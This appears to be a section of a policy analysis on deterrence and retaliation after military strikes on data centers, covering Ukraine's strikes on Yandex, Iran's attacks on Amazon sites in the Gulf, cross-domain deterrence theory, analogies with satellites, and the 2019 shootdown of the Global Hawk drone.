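The Yandex strikes damaged Russia's everyday internet services and its AI research, but the services recovered much faster. The strikes disrupted banking, online shopping, navigation, ride-hailing and Yandex's virtual assistant. Some commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. By 11 November most services were working again, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), though the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and that the remaining 3% was permanently lost.

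The Moscow Times reports that the sites hit in October account for roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity. The figure comes from an article it published on 12 October, before the attacks on Sberbank and VKontakte, so it probably covers only Yandex's share.

The supercomputers are a more serious loss. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, the most powerful and third most powerful supercomputers that Russian owners had publicly disclosed. Yandex's other supercomputer, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. All three were out of service indefinitely by mid-October, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which republishes an article by the science news site T-invariant. The four specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that the damage was serious. They thought that soot and smoke could have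 ruined equipment the fire didn't reach, that cleaning might take months, and that replacing damaged chips could take years.

These specialists were judging from outside Yandex, which has disclosed little about the damage. Their estimate of how long replacement would take is still credible, because it depends mainly on export controls and shortages. The three machines ran on Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia cannot easily buy, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Even with enough money, Yandex could not replace the chips quickly, so their purchase price understates the loss.

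Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have minimal effect on the global race. Both can be right, because Russia was not close to the front of the race before the strikes. A university aligned with the Kremlin put its lag behind American and Chinese AI at three to five years at most. The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of 2022. T-invariant warned that Russia might now fall behind Kazakhstan.

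The case therefore does not test the parity motive. Ukraine was not competing with Russia to build a decisive AI model, so there was no lead for a strike to cancel. Some news reports nevertheless described the strikes as an attempt to hold back Russian AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, for example, describes them as appearing to target Moscow's AI ambitions. The choice of sites only partly supports that view. Sasovo and Vladimir held supercomputers and Balakovo was an AI hub, but none of Yandex's three supercomputers was at Kaluga, and the St. Petersburg site served a social network. Ukraine could have picked all five to punish Russia and disrupt its daily life, with the damage to AI as an added benefit.

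### Was the Sberbank site running?

Reports differ on the data center that Ukraine hit at Balakovo. KSL calls it Russia's biggest, and CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes it similarly. The Associated Press lists it among the key data centers that Ukraine's drones had knocked out. The Kyiv Independent and the Council on Foreign Relations describe it as under construction.

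Most likely, the building was unfinished and "biggest" referred to its planned size. The two sources that directly address the question agree, and a site can be called the biggest in the country before it starts operating. Part of it may have been operating, since companies often open large data centers in stages. The banking disruption that Russians reported in October does not show whether it was, because the disruption could have come from the Yandex cloud that other firms rented.

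If the site was unfinished, Sberbank lost compute it was about to gain, and its customers may hardly have noticed. Such an attack would be a poor way to punish the public, but it is close to the aim of the MAIM proposal, which is to stop a rival's project before it can start. It also makes it harder to judge whether a reply was proportionate, because a government can count the servers it has lost but has to guess what an empty hall would have contained.

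### Why similar strikes did unequal harm

The data centers that Russia hit in Ukraine provided internet access, hosting, television and telephone services, and none of those named in press reports is known to have held a large AI system. Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator, was among the worst affected companies. In October its chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said Russia had struck the company eight times in ten days, hitting data centers and warehouses and causing tens of millions of dollars in damage (Culverwell, 2026, *Russian attack damages Ukraine telecoms giant, killing 1*). Kyivstar's revenue was nearly $1.2 billion in the previous year, so it could probably afford the loss.

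Russia hit more companies, while Ukraine hit bigger sites. The effects also differed because of where each country kept its data. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia's policy of "digital sovereignty", meaning state control over its networks and data, requires companies to store all data in Russia. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that this made Russia's systems relatively easy to take down.

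If a strike destroys a building that holds a Ukrainian government database, an agency with a copy in another European country can reconnect to that copy once it has a working line. The copy is farther from Russia, and to destroy it Russia would have to attack a country that is not fighting it, which would be a far graver step than hitting another office block in Kyiv. A Russian agency that loses a database needs a second copy inside Russia, where the same Ukrainian drones can reach it.

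Yandex had backups in Russia and had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers. It then lost three of them in four days. Spare capacity for one failure works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely hit several distant sites in the same week, but an enemy can choose to hit them all. If the six sites had been the same size, each of the remaining three would have had to carry twice its normal load, and the three that Yandex lost included its largest.

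Foreign backups did not protect Ukraine from everything. A copy of a database in another country can't reconnect a household whose internet provider has lost the equipment on its street, and Cosmonova's television channels went off the air despite Ukraine's general preparations. Backups also can't replace AI chips, though Ukraine had few large AI machines to lose.

So Russia could not have answered the loss of Chervonenkis with an equal loss to Ukraine, however many data centers it hit. This is a more extreme form of Manzo's problem of the two satellites. The mirror strikes gave Ukraine, the weaker state by most military measures, a way to do more harm to Russia's data centers than Russia had done to Ukraine's.

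### How Russia adapted

On 2 November Putin signed a decree requiring private data centers to set aside 10% of their available space and capacity for the state. A special government commission will decide when to use the reserve, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026), and Hyatt reports that owners must make it accessible within 24 hours of notice. Because the decree creates no new capacity, in the next emergency it would let government systems keep running while private customers had to look for other hosting.

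They would have trouble finding it in Russia, where companies had already taken nearly 90% of cloud capacity by November, according to Kommersant. The reserve could absorb much of what is left, depending on how the commission counts it.

Yevgeny Svidersky of the cloud company ITGlobal.com told Kommersant that demand for foreign data centers had risen noticeably, particularly in Kazakhstan. The Kyiv Independent, citing Kommersant, says that some companies have begun to move services out of Russia and others want only a backup abroad. The government also loosened its own rule in the November decree, which permits the temporary use of foreign computing capacity to support Russian information systems, according to *Путін зобов’язав приватні дата-центри у РФ резервувати 10% потужностей для потреб держави* by Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service.

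Russia is copying part of Ukraine's arrangement. Servers in Kazakhstan would be much harder for Ukraine to attack, because a strike would hit a country it is not at war with. But they would also make Russian companies depend on a foreign government, which Russia's policy of digital sovereignty was meant to avoid.

A slower plan is to build underground. On 25 October Russian state-controlled media reported that the Digital Development Ministry had proposed underground data centers with camouflage and drone defenses. The state telecoms operator Rostelecom has discussed building protected sites with the mining company Nornickel, according to *"Ростелеком" планирует строить подземные дата-центры из-за атак БПЛА*, an article by Radio Free Europe's Russian service. Such construction is slow, as Hendrycks and his co-authors noted, so it will not protect Russia's existing sites in the present war.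 Russia will also have fewer chips to put in the new sites.

These measures will weaken any later mirror strike. Russia evidently did not expect the first one, although it had been hitting the same kind of target in Ukraine for two weeks. Its air defenses were also stretched, and Reiners said it had too few to cover such a large country. An attacker that knows what happened in October 2026 is unlikely to be caught off guard in the same way, so its victim's first retaliation will probably achieve less than Ukraine's did.

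### The strikes after October

Russia continued to attack Ukraine's digital infrastructure into December. Culverwell reports that a Russian attack on 1 December damaged a Kyivstar office in Dnipro, killing one contractor and injuring another. The company said its network was not disrupted. In the first days of the month, Russia's Defense Ministry announced hits on a data center at Vyshhorod, near Kyiv, and on a regional one in Dnipro. *Армия России поразила в Киевской области ЦОД, задействованный в интересах ВСУ* (Алешин, 2026), from the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, relays both claims. On 7 December the ministry said it had struck an Ukrtelecom data center in Kharkiv, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026). The ministry's announcements don't prove what Russia hit, but they show that it still wanted to be seen attacking data centers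 two months after Sasovo.

The ministry used wording that had become routine. It named the Vyshhorod and Kharkiv sites alongside electrical substations and said that each served Ukraine's armed forces or arms industry. It did not describe the strikes as revenge for the strike on Yandex.

Ukraine's campaign is harder to follow after October. The Kyiv Independent's list of Ukrainian strikes, published on 10 November, ends with St. Petersburg on 18 October. Hyatt wrote in early November that Ukraine had continued to target Russian data centers, but the latest strike he dates was on 16 October. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, counts six Russian regions where data centers were struck, but the five known sites are in five regions. There may have been a sixth target, or the count may be wrong.

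If Ukraine meant to make Russia stop striking data centers, it failed. Russia might have hit even more of them without the threat of a reply, and no count of strikes is good enough to rule that out. But the two sides had little restraint left to offer each other, since by 2026 each was already attacking the other's energy supplies and businesses. Culverwell places the data center strikes within a wider Russian campaign against Ukrainian companies, from steelworks to postal services, which the Economy Ministry thought could cost them $10 billion in the year. A deal would have required Russia to spare data centers while continuing the rest of that campaign, in return for a Ukrainian promise to spare Yandex. Neither government is known to have made such an offer.

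The strikes worked much better as punishment. They did lasting damage to a part of the Russian economy that was central to Putin's plans for growth, and they forced him to weaken a rule he had promoted for years.

Russia's response is also some evidence about nuclear risk. Ukraine had disabled the best AI machines known to exist in Russia, a nuclear-armed state, and Russia answered with the same conventional drones and missiles it had already been using. Putin warned that the Ukrainians "should have thought carefully about the consequences", but the remarks quoted by Meduza and The Moscow Times contain no nuclear threat. But the stakes were fairly low. Most services returned within weeks, Russia was not close to winning an AI race, and the strikes did not endanger the state. A government that had just lost its lead in superintelligence might see the strike as a much greater threat.

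Both sides also had few thresholds left to cross. Zelensky was already fighting a war and had to decide whether to add a class of target, whereas a government at peace that lost its largest AI site would have to decide whether to go to war.

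## What followed Iran's strikes on American-owned data centers in the Gulf?

Unlike Ukraine, which hit Russian data centers because Russia had hit Ukrainian ones, Iran hit data centers in the Gulf in response to a different kind of attack. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and neither is known to have hit an Iranian data center before Iran struck three Amazon-owned ones in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's retaliation was cross-domain, and data centers were only some of its targets. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, describes heavy Iranian fire on the Gulf states' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and interprets the campaign as a way to counter military might with economic pain.

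### The first strikes

Sources disagree about when the strikes took place. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026), published on the morning of Monday 2 March, reported that "objects" had struck Amazon's Emirati data center on Sunday and started a fire, so the first strike came on 1 March. The Intercept puts the attacks three days after the bombing began, which would be 3 March. DigiTimes gives 8 March for the Emirati site, nearly a week after Semafor reported the fire. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote on 9 March that drones or missiles had hit all three sites "last week". Iran probably hit the first site on 1 March and the other two the same day or soon after.

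It is also unclear whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site. Iran's Fars News Agency said the site was a deliberate target, while DigiTimes reports that a nearby strike affected it. Iran may have aimed at the building and missed, or later taken credit for damage it had not planned.

The strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The American military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including its use of Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Kahn found no evidence on whether the strikes disrupted this work.

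### The bank in Tehran

Early on 11 March a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a large state bank. Reports differ on whether the United States, Israel or both fired it. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) does not name the attacker. Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026) blames Israel in its headline, and Stratfor's *MENA* (2026), citing Reuters, blames both countries. The CNN article in Egypt Independent says that Iran had bombarded its neighbours' data centers and that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's". It does not name the site, but Phoenix Television's *美伊战事新变化：数据中心成为重点打击目标* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report, lists a bank data center in Tehran among those hit.

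The missile strike on Bank Sepah looks like an attempt to stop the pay of Iran's armed forces. According to The Jerusalem Post, the bank is largely responsible for paying them, including the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the missile reportedly hit while the bank was processing their salaries. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the same bank the day before. An attacker trying to stop the pay would have had reason to hit the building whether or not Iran had struck Amazon. CNN's word "responded" suggests retaliation in kind, but no American or Israeli official is known to have described the strike that way.

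Iran treated the strike on its bank's data center as an attack on a bank. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that a branch of the country's oldest bank had been bombed "while full of employees". A military spokesman promised to hit economic and banking interests linked to the United States and Israel, according to CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026). Two days later a drone slightly damaged a building in Dubai's financial center, where Goldman Sachs has offices, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If that was the promised retaliation, Iran was answering an attack on a bank in kind. The American side could have described the missile that hit the Iranian bank's data center as a reply in kind to Iran's strikes on American-owned data centers. Whether a reply is in kind depends on which class of target the victim thinks it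 has lost, and a bank's data center can be classed as a bank or as a data center.

### From lists of companies to more missiles

Iran also widened its threats to technology companies on 11 March. The Tasnim News Agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. Six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In a separate notice that month, the Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, iFeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports. In April the Guards threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google, among others, according to Nicol-Schwarz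 and Lim's *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

Iran is known to have struck a much narrower set of targets than it listed. The Intercept found that only Amazon's data centers were known to have come under fire. Amazon reported a new war-related disruption in Bahrain in late March, according to another CNN article in Egypt Independent. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) says that Iranian drones struck Bahrain again in April. CNN's August article calls an attack on 30 April the "initial" one on the Bahrain site, which contradicts CNN's earlier reporting.

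The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June to end the war, but American attacks resumed on 8 July, and the next day President Trump declared that the ceasefire was over. On 19 July news reports said that American forces had hit the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. Two days later the Revolutionary Guards announced an attack on Amazon's data center in Bahrain and called it a response to the Darkhovin strike, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Iran also said on Telegram that it had hit the data center again because Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

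Both explanations could be true, since the first explains the timing and the second the choice of building, but a planner in Washington would draw different lessons from them. Sparing Iran's nuclear sites might protect Amazon if Darkhovin was the reason, but if the reason was Amazon's military contracts, the company would remain a target for as long as the war lasted.

It is unclear what the July attack destroyed. Fars said several cruise missiles had destroyed the site, while Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) noted that Amazon's status page showed no change in service, but this is weak evidence because Amazon's services in Bahrain had already been disrupted for months. On 24 July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the "remaining" building, according to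 RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026), so their first announcement had evidently overstated the damage. CNN later cited satellite images of extensive damage but did not say which attack had caused it. MigNews' *Генштаб ВС Ирана заявил об уничтожении крупного дата-центра в ОАЭ* (2026) reported an Iranian military spokesman's claim on 22 July that a large data center in the Emirates had also been destroyed, but there is no known confirmation.

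### Threats for the next round

By October Iran was using the threat of attacks on data centers as leverage. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Revolutionary Guards commander who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that the region's data centers, AI sites and communications cables could be attacked if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), an Associated Press report. He spoke as negotiations to end the war were stalling, and called the latest American response insufficient. Later that month the threat also covered oil infrastructure, in seven Gulf countries, according to Vedomosti's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026).

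Rezaei went further in a CNN interview at the end of November. He said that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" and claimed that strikes on the data centers would cause a financial crisis worse than the 1929 crash, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying that no American family's investments would escape.

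The comparison with 1929 is far-fetched. The first phase of the largest Gulf project costs about $30 billion, less than the estimated $45 billion cost of replacing the New Carlisle site alone. Frightened investors could multiply the loss, but the strikes between March and July did not set off a crash. The threat is more credible on a smaller scale, because Iran has already hit data centers several times and will have more to threaten as the Gulf states keep building.

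### The damage that lasted

Amazon announced on 15 September, six months after the first strikes, that it had been "unable to restore access to the resources and data" in part of its Gulf network. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that this applied to anything customers had kept at two of the damaged facilities and nowhere else. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

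Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones" (AZs), groups of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. Amazon admitted, in a statement quoted by Tangermann, that the damage covered several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Yandex found much the same in October. A Gulf bank that stored copies of its data in two zones could have lost both, but another copy in Europe would have survived.

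Iran's threats also changed construction plans. In 2025 the Emirates and the United States had agreed on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. One gigawatt of it was to be Stargate UAE, a project of OpenAI and its partners that Iran had explicitly threatened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In September six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were quietly revising the plan (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus.

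According to iFeng, the first phase of the campus will go ahead with better protection, and the rest will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and extra power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive servers, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company building the campus, said work was on schedule and that it was continually reviewing the details.

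Iran's strikes have not driven the data center industry out of the Gulf. The Middle East Institute argues that the attacks were meant to make global investors nervous about these projects and failed. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* also describes continued building, although the Stargate campus has reportedly dropped that name for its first phase. But CNN reports that insurance costs for data centers are rising fast and that some insurers will not cover certain risks. Iran has therefore made every new site more expensive without having to hit it, and the Emirates will also have to pay for concrete, interceptors and duplicate equipment.

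### Who was the victim?

It was less clear which government had been attacked in the Gulf than in Russia's strikes on Kyiv. Amazon, an American company, owned the machines, but they stood in the Emirates and Bahrain and held data belonging to many kinds of customers. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that from Iran's point of view Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

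In law, a data center's location matters more than its owner's nationality. By the reasoning of the *Oil Platforms* case, the Emirates and Bahrain had the clearest right of self-defence, and the United States needed a request from them to act on their behalf. But the United States was already bombing Iran and did not wait for a new justification.

The host governments had good reasons not to escalate. Their refineries and airports were within reach of the same drones, and their plans for growth depended on a reputation for safety. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, described the war as an "economic earthquake" for states that had long presented themselves as havens. Destroying an Iranian data center would gain them little if Iran then struck a hotel. Bahrain reported intercepting the July attack, and the Emirates redesigned their campus. CNN counted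 at least five attacks on data centers and attributed them to Iran and the United States, not to the Gulf states.

The United States had ample means to retaliate but less reason to do so over Amazon. Iran had not struck American soil, and the losses fell on a private company and its mostly foreign customers. When American forces bombed Iran on ten consecutive nights in July, their commanders said they were reducing its ability to attack commercial shipping. An extra strike to avenge a data center would have been hard to notice among the others. Even if the United States chose Bank Sepah as a target in response to the strikes on Amazon, Iran gave no sign that it understood the choice that way.

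Amazon, which had no weapons and no right to use force, told customers to move their data to other regions and promised to replace damaged equipment. Customers who lost the only copy of their records suffered some of the most lasting harm and had no say in how anyone responded.

This division helped Iran, because each party that might have retaliated could reasonably leave the response to another. Iran could also destroy American property without attacking American territory. It did attack the territory of two neighbours, but it was already bombarding their oil industries.

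### Why Iran had little to fear from a mirror strike

Iran has no known AI site remotely comparable to those planned in Abu Dhabi, so an enemy that wanted to retaliate in kind had few targets. Bank Sepah's data center mattered because it was used to pay soldiers, not because of its computing power. There was also no motive to restore parity, because Iran had no lead in AI.

Iran also had less to lose from an exchange of strikes on data centers. A drone is cheap and an AI data center costs billions, while a matching strike on Iran would have disrupted mostly ordinary banking and government services. That disruption would still hurt, as the missing salaries showed, but it was small compared with the bombing campaign Iran was already suffering. Mallory's warning about aggressors with nothing left to lose applies in a milder form, because Iran had hardly any compute to lose in July but still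 had plenty of other targets, including its power plants and oil exports.

A threat to retaliate in kind would therefore do little to deter a state like Iran. The more a country and its allies depend on large data centers, the less it gains from a rule that allows strikes on data centers only in retaliation for strikes on data centers, unless the enemy depends on them too.

### Extending deterrence to data

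In her CSIS article, Harding proposes that the United States declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. The owner's government, rather than the host's, would then count as the victim, so nobody could wait for someone else to respond. She would keep the list of companies vague to protect many of them without limiting Washington's options, and she wants the first test of the policy "met with decisive force". She also calls for faster intelligence sharing with the companies and suggests that the government consider acting as a backup insurer where their insurance excludes acts of war.

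The vagueness is useful because a published list would show an enemy which companies it could safely attack. But Schelling thought that limits hold best when they are simple and conspicuous, and an enemy that cannot tell whether a company counts as critical may find out by attacking a minor one. Washington would then have to use decisive force over a warehouse of little value or leave its new policy unenforced the first time it was tested. It would also have to decide whether the promise covered cyberattacks, which data centers have faced for years, or only bombs and drones.

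A declaration in Washington would not change whose territory had been attacked. The United States would need to agree in advance with the Emirates, Bahrain and other hosts on when it could defend them and from which bases. Those governments might hesitate, because an American promise to retaliate for a strike on an Amazon data center could commit them to a war when they would prefer to rebuild quietly.

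The Gulf war also gives reason to doubt that the threat would work against an enemy already under attack. The United States was bombing Iran every night when the Revolutionary Guards announced the July strike on Bahrain. To deter that strike, Harding's policy would have had to threaten something worse than those raids, and Iran would have had to believe that it could avoid this by sparing Amazon. The policy has a better chance with a state that is at peace with the United States and wants to remain so.

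Her proposals on intelligence and insurance are less dramatic and easier to carry out. Early warning would give a company time to copy data to another continent, which would have saved many of the records Amazon could not restore. Public insurance would weaken Rezaei's threat by shifting part of the loss from investors to American taxpayers. But it would also encourage companies to build within range of Iranian drones.

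Harding does not say what the decisive force should hit. Iran's data centers could hardly be the target, so the United States would have to choose something Iran values more.

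## When does the answer fall on other economic or military targets?

A state that would gain little by hitting its attacker's data centers can still threaten the attacker's fuel, trade or armed forces. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines cross-domain deterrence as using one type of threat to discourage another type of behaviour, such as threatening a military strike to prevent a cyberattack. American officials began using the term around 2010 out of concern about satellites and computer networks, but the practice is ancient. Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army, while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. In 1940 Germany could not invade Britain past the Royal Navy, so it tried to destroy the Royal Air Force first and later sent submarines against British shipping.

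In each case a state avoided the contest it expected to lose. Lindsay and Gartzke draw a comparison with a duel, in which an expert fencer will prefer swords, while a poor one may choose pistols even though he is then more likely to die. A victim with fragile data centers and a strong navy has a similar reason to blockade the attacker's ports rather than strike its data centers.

What counts as an advantage depends on what the state wants. Lindsay and Gartzke separate "winning", which means getting one's way by force if necessary, from "warning", which means making one's intentions so clear that nobody has to fight. Aircraft are good at destroying an advancing army, but they can fly home, so stationing them near a border is a weak promise to fight. Ground troops are harder to withdraw, which is why American soldiers in Cold War Europe made a convincing tripwire. Cyberattacks keep costs and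 risks low but are poor for warning. A government that reveals how it would break into a network helps the owner block the attack, and a vague threat of hacking frightens few people.

A state whose data centers have been attacked may do useful damage by quietly sabotaging the attacker's computers. But if it wants to discourage another attack, a visible strike on a port or an air base is a clearer warning.

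### More threats, less clarity

Attackers look for harmful acts that no existing threat clearly covers, and Lindsay and Gartzke argue that this is partly a result of successful deterrence. A state that is afraid to attack its rival's army may attack its satellites or networks instead, because nobody has said what the penalty would be. Data centers could attract attackers for the same reason. A threat to retaliate by any suitable means would partly solve this problem, because the attacker could no longer protect itself by guarding its own data centers.

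A reply against other targets is harder to interpret than one in kind. Lindsay and Gartzke borrow an idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory: the more messages a sender might have sent, the more a receiver learns from the one that arrives. If a victim has *n* equally likely replies, its choice carries log₂ *n* bits of information, so two possible replies give one bit and eight give three. A government with a long list of targets could therefore send a more precise message, but only if the enemy knows what each target means. A prompt reply in kind is easy to understand, as Schelling argued, but the enemy might not know whether a strike on a warehouse was a response to the data center attack, to a power cut the month before, or to no specific act.

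In 2010 the Pentagon convened scholars and industry experts, who worried that new weapons had no history of use from which both sides could learn what was proportionate, so one side's attempt to calm a crisis might provoke the other into attacking first. Manzo found that neither the American government nor its potential adversaries had a shared framework for ranking attacks on satellites and networks. The same difficulty would arise if a victim chose a refinery because it seemed a milder target than a data center, but the attacker depended on that refinery for a tenth of its fuel.

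### What steers a victim away from data centers

Some attackers have few data centers or care little about them, as Iran's case showed. Others may have put theirs underground or in a third country. An attacker's ships still have to leave port, and its pipelines and offshore platforms may be much closer to the victim's forces than a data center deep inland.

A government that wants to put quick pressure on its attacker also has reason to pass over sites used only for training AI models. If it destroys one, the attacker's public may notice nothing for months, until a new model fails to appear, whereas people feel fuel shortages much sooner. This reasoning does not necessarily extend to cloud data centers, because losing one can disrupt everyday services. When Ukrainian drones shut down Yandex's site at Vladimir, people in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could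 not order taxis, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026).

The victim may also care more about surviving the next attack than about punishing the last one. The best target is then whatever the attacker would use next, such as a drone depot, a missile battery or a team of hackers, none of which would be disabled by destroying the attacker's data center. A strike on a military target is also easier to justify legally and need not deprive civilians of anything. But the attacker may read a strike on its forces as the start of a campaign to disarm it, especially if the same bases hold weapons it is keeping for a larger war.

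Ease of attack is a reason to retaliate in kind. According to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News, refineries and warehouses are easy targets, but data centers are even easier because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. A victim with few long-range weapons may get more from them by aiming at data centers, if the attacker has any worth hitting.

### Would the victim lose more in a matching exchange?

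American strategists have debated this question in connection with satellites, especially since China destroyed one in a 2007 weapons test. U.S. forces depend on satellites for communication, navigation and intelligence more than any other country's forces do. In *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* (2010), Forrest Morgan of RAND started from the premise that this dependence made trying to "win" a fight in space a losing policy, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He recommended threatening attackers with punishment while making attacks less useful to them. *Gaming Space* (2018), a later RAND study by Morgan, McLeod and colleagues, repeats the warning that such a war would probably be costly for the United States even if it won.

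In Manzo's example of the two satellites, an even trade hurt the more dependent side more, and repeating the trade widens the gap. Suppose each of the victim's satellites adds five points to its military strength, and each of the rival's adds two. If the rival destroys ten satellites and the victim destroys ten in return, the victim loses 50 points and the rival loses 20. Each matched shot adds three points to the gap, so a promise to match every shot commits the victim to a contest that gets worse for it the longer it lasts. To inflict an equal loss in the first round, the victim would have to destroy 25 satellites, which would no longer look like a matching reply. It could instead destroy ships, radars or air bases worth 50 points to the rival.

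Finch and Steene (2011), writing in *Finding Space in Deterrence* while they ran the Pentagon's space policy office, also argued that retaliation for an attack on satellites "need not, and should not, be limited" to space. They wanted it to draw on diplomatic, economic and military measures. They compared satellites with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, both superpowers were vulnerable to nuclear attack and had equally much to lose. Satellites are vulnerable on both sides too, but "mutual dependence is absent", and the more a country relies on its satellites, the more it tempts an enemy to attack them.

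The parallel with data centers is close when the victim runs its banks, offices and armed forces on computers in a few large buildings and the attacker does not. The objection to retaliating in kind weakens if the attacker builds its own AI industry.

A state that hesitates to destroy satellites in retaliation might still be willing to destroy data centers. The Stimson Center volume *Anti-satellite Weapons, Deterrence and Sino-American Space Relations* (2013) points out that destroying a satellite can be self-defeating, because the debris can hit the attacker's own satellites. A wrecked data center does no comparable damage to other data centers.

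A state's dependence on its AI data centers can also change, and governments can misjudge it. CNA (2025), an American military research organisation, expects large constellations of satellites in low orbits to reduce the advantage of striking first, because losing a few matters less. Spreading AI chips over many sites should have a similar effect. It would also make a mirror strike safer for the victim, because the next attack on its data centers would do less harm. Burdette (2025) complains that warnings about satellites as America's "Achilles heel" are often vague and lack technical support. Claims that a country could not function without its AI data centers deserve the same suspicion. A government that overestimates its dependence might give up a mirror strike that would have served it well.

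Even if the satellite argument persuades a government to retaliate against other targets, it still has to decide how hard to hit. Karl Mueller, writing in the Stimson Center volume, observed that an enemy might attack satellites because this could cause serious economic damage without killing many people or striking the victim's homeland. This would make retaliation awkward. A data center usually stands on the victim's own soil, so a forceful answer is easier to justify, but the attack may still kill nobody. If the victim responds by sinking a warship with 200 sailors aboard, many governments will see the victim as the one that escalated. Flanagan, Martin and colleagues, in *A Framework of Deterrence in Space Operations*, recommend carefully calibrated retaliation for attacks in space, "though not necessarily in kind".

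Threatening heavy retaliation for every attack may also be unrealistic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* reports on a study that found it might be "extremely challenging" to deter every attack, but possible to deter the most escalatory, such as those that kill people or create debris. A state with hundreds of data centers could likewise reserve its threat to strike refineries or air bases for the destruction of a major site, since few attackers would believe it would bomb a refinery over an hour-long website outage.

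### A drone over the Gulf, June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, and the United States said it was over international waters. The drone cost well over $100 million but carried no crew. President Trump approved air strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then cancelled them at the last minute. He said a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he did not consider proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

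American officials told reporters that the military's Cyber Command had attacked Iranian computers instead. They said the attack hit systems that controlled missile launches and a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran's telecommunications minister said that no American cyberattack had succeeded. On 24 June the United States also imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

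Responding in a different domain reduced the violence. Iran had used a missile, and the cancelled American air strikes would probably have killed many people, but the actual American reply is not known to have killed anyone.

The cyberattack was less successful as a warning. Iran seized a British-flagged tanker on 19 July, and in September the United States blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq. This result fits Lindsay and Gartzke's account, since a cyberattack may damage a database without showing the enemy how far the attacker is prepared to go. The cancelled strikes might not have stopped Iran either, and could have started a larger war.

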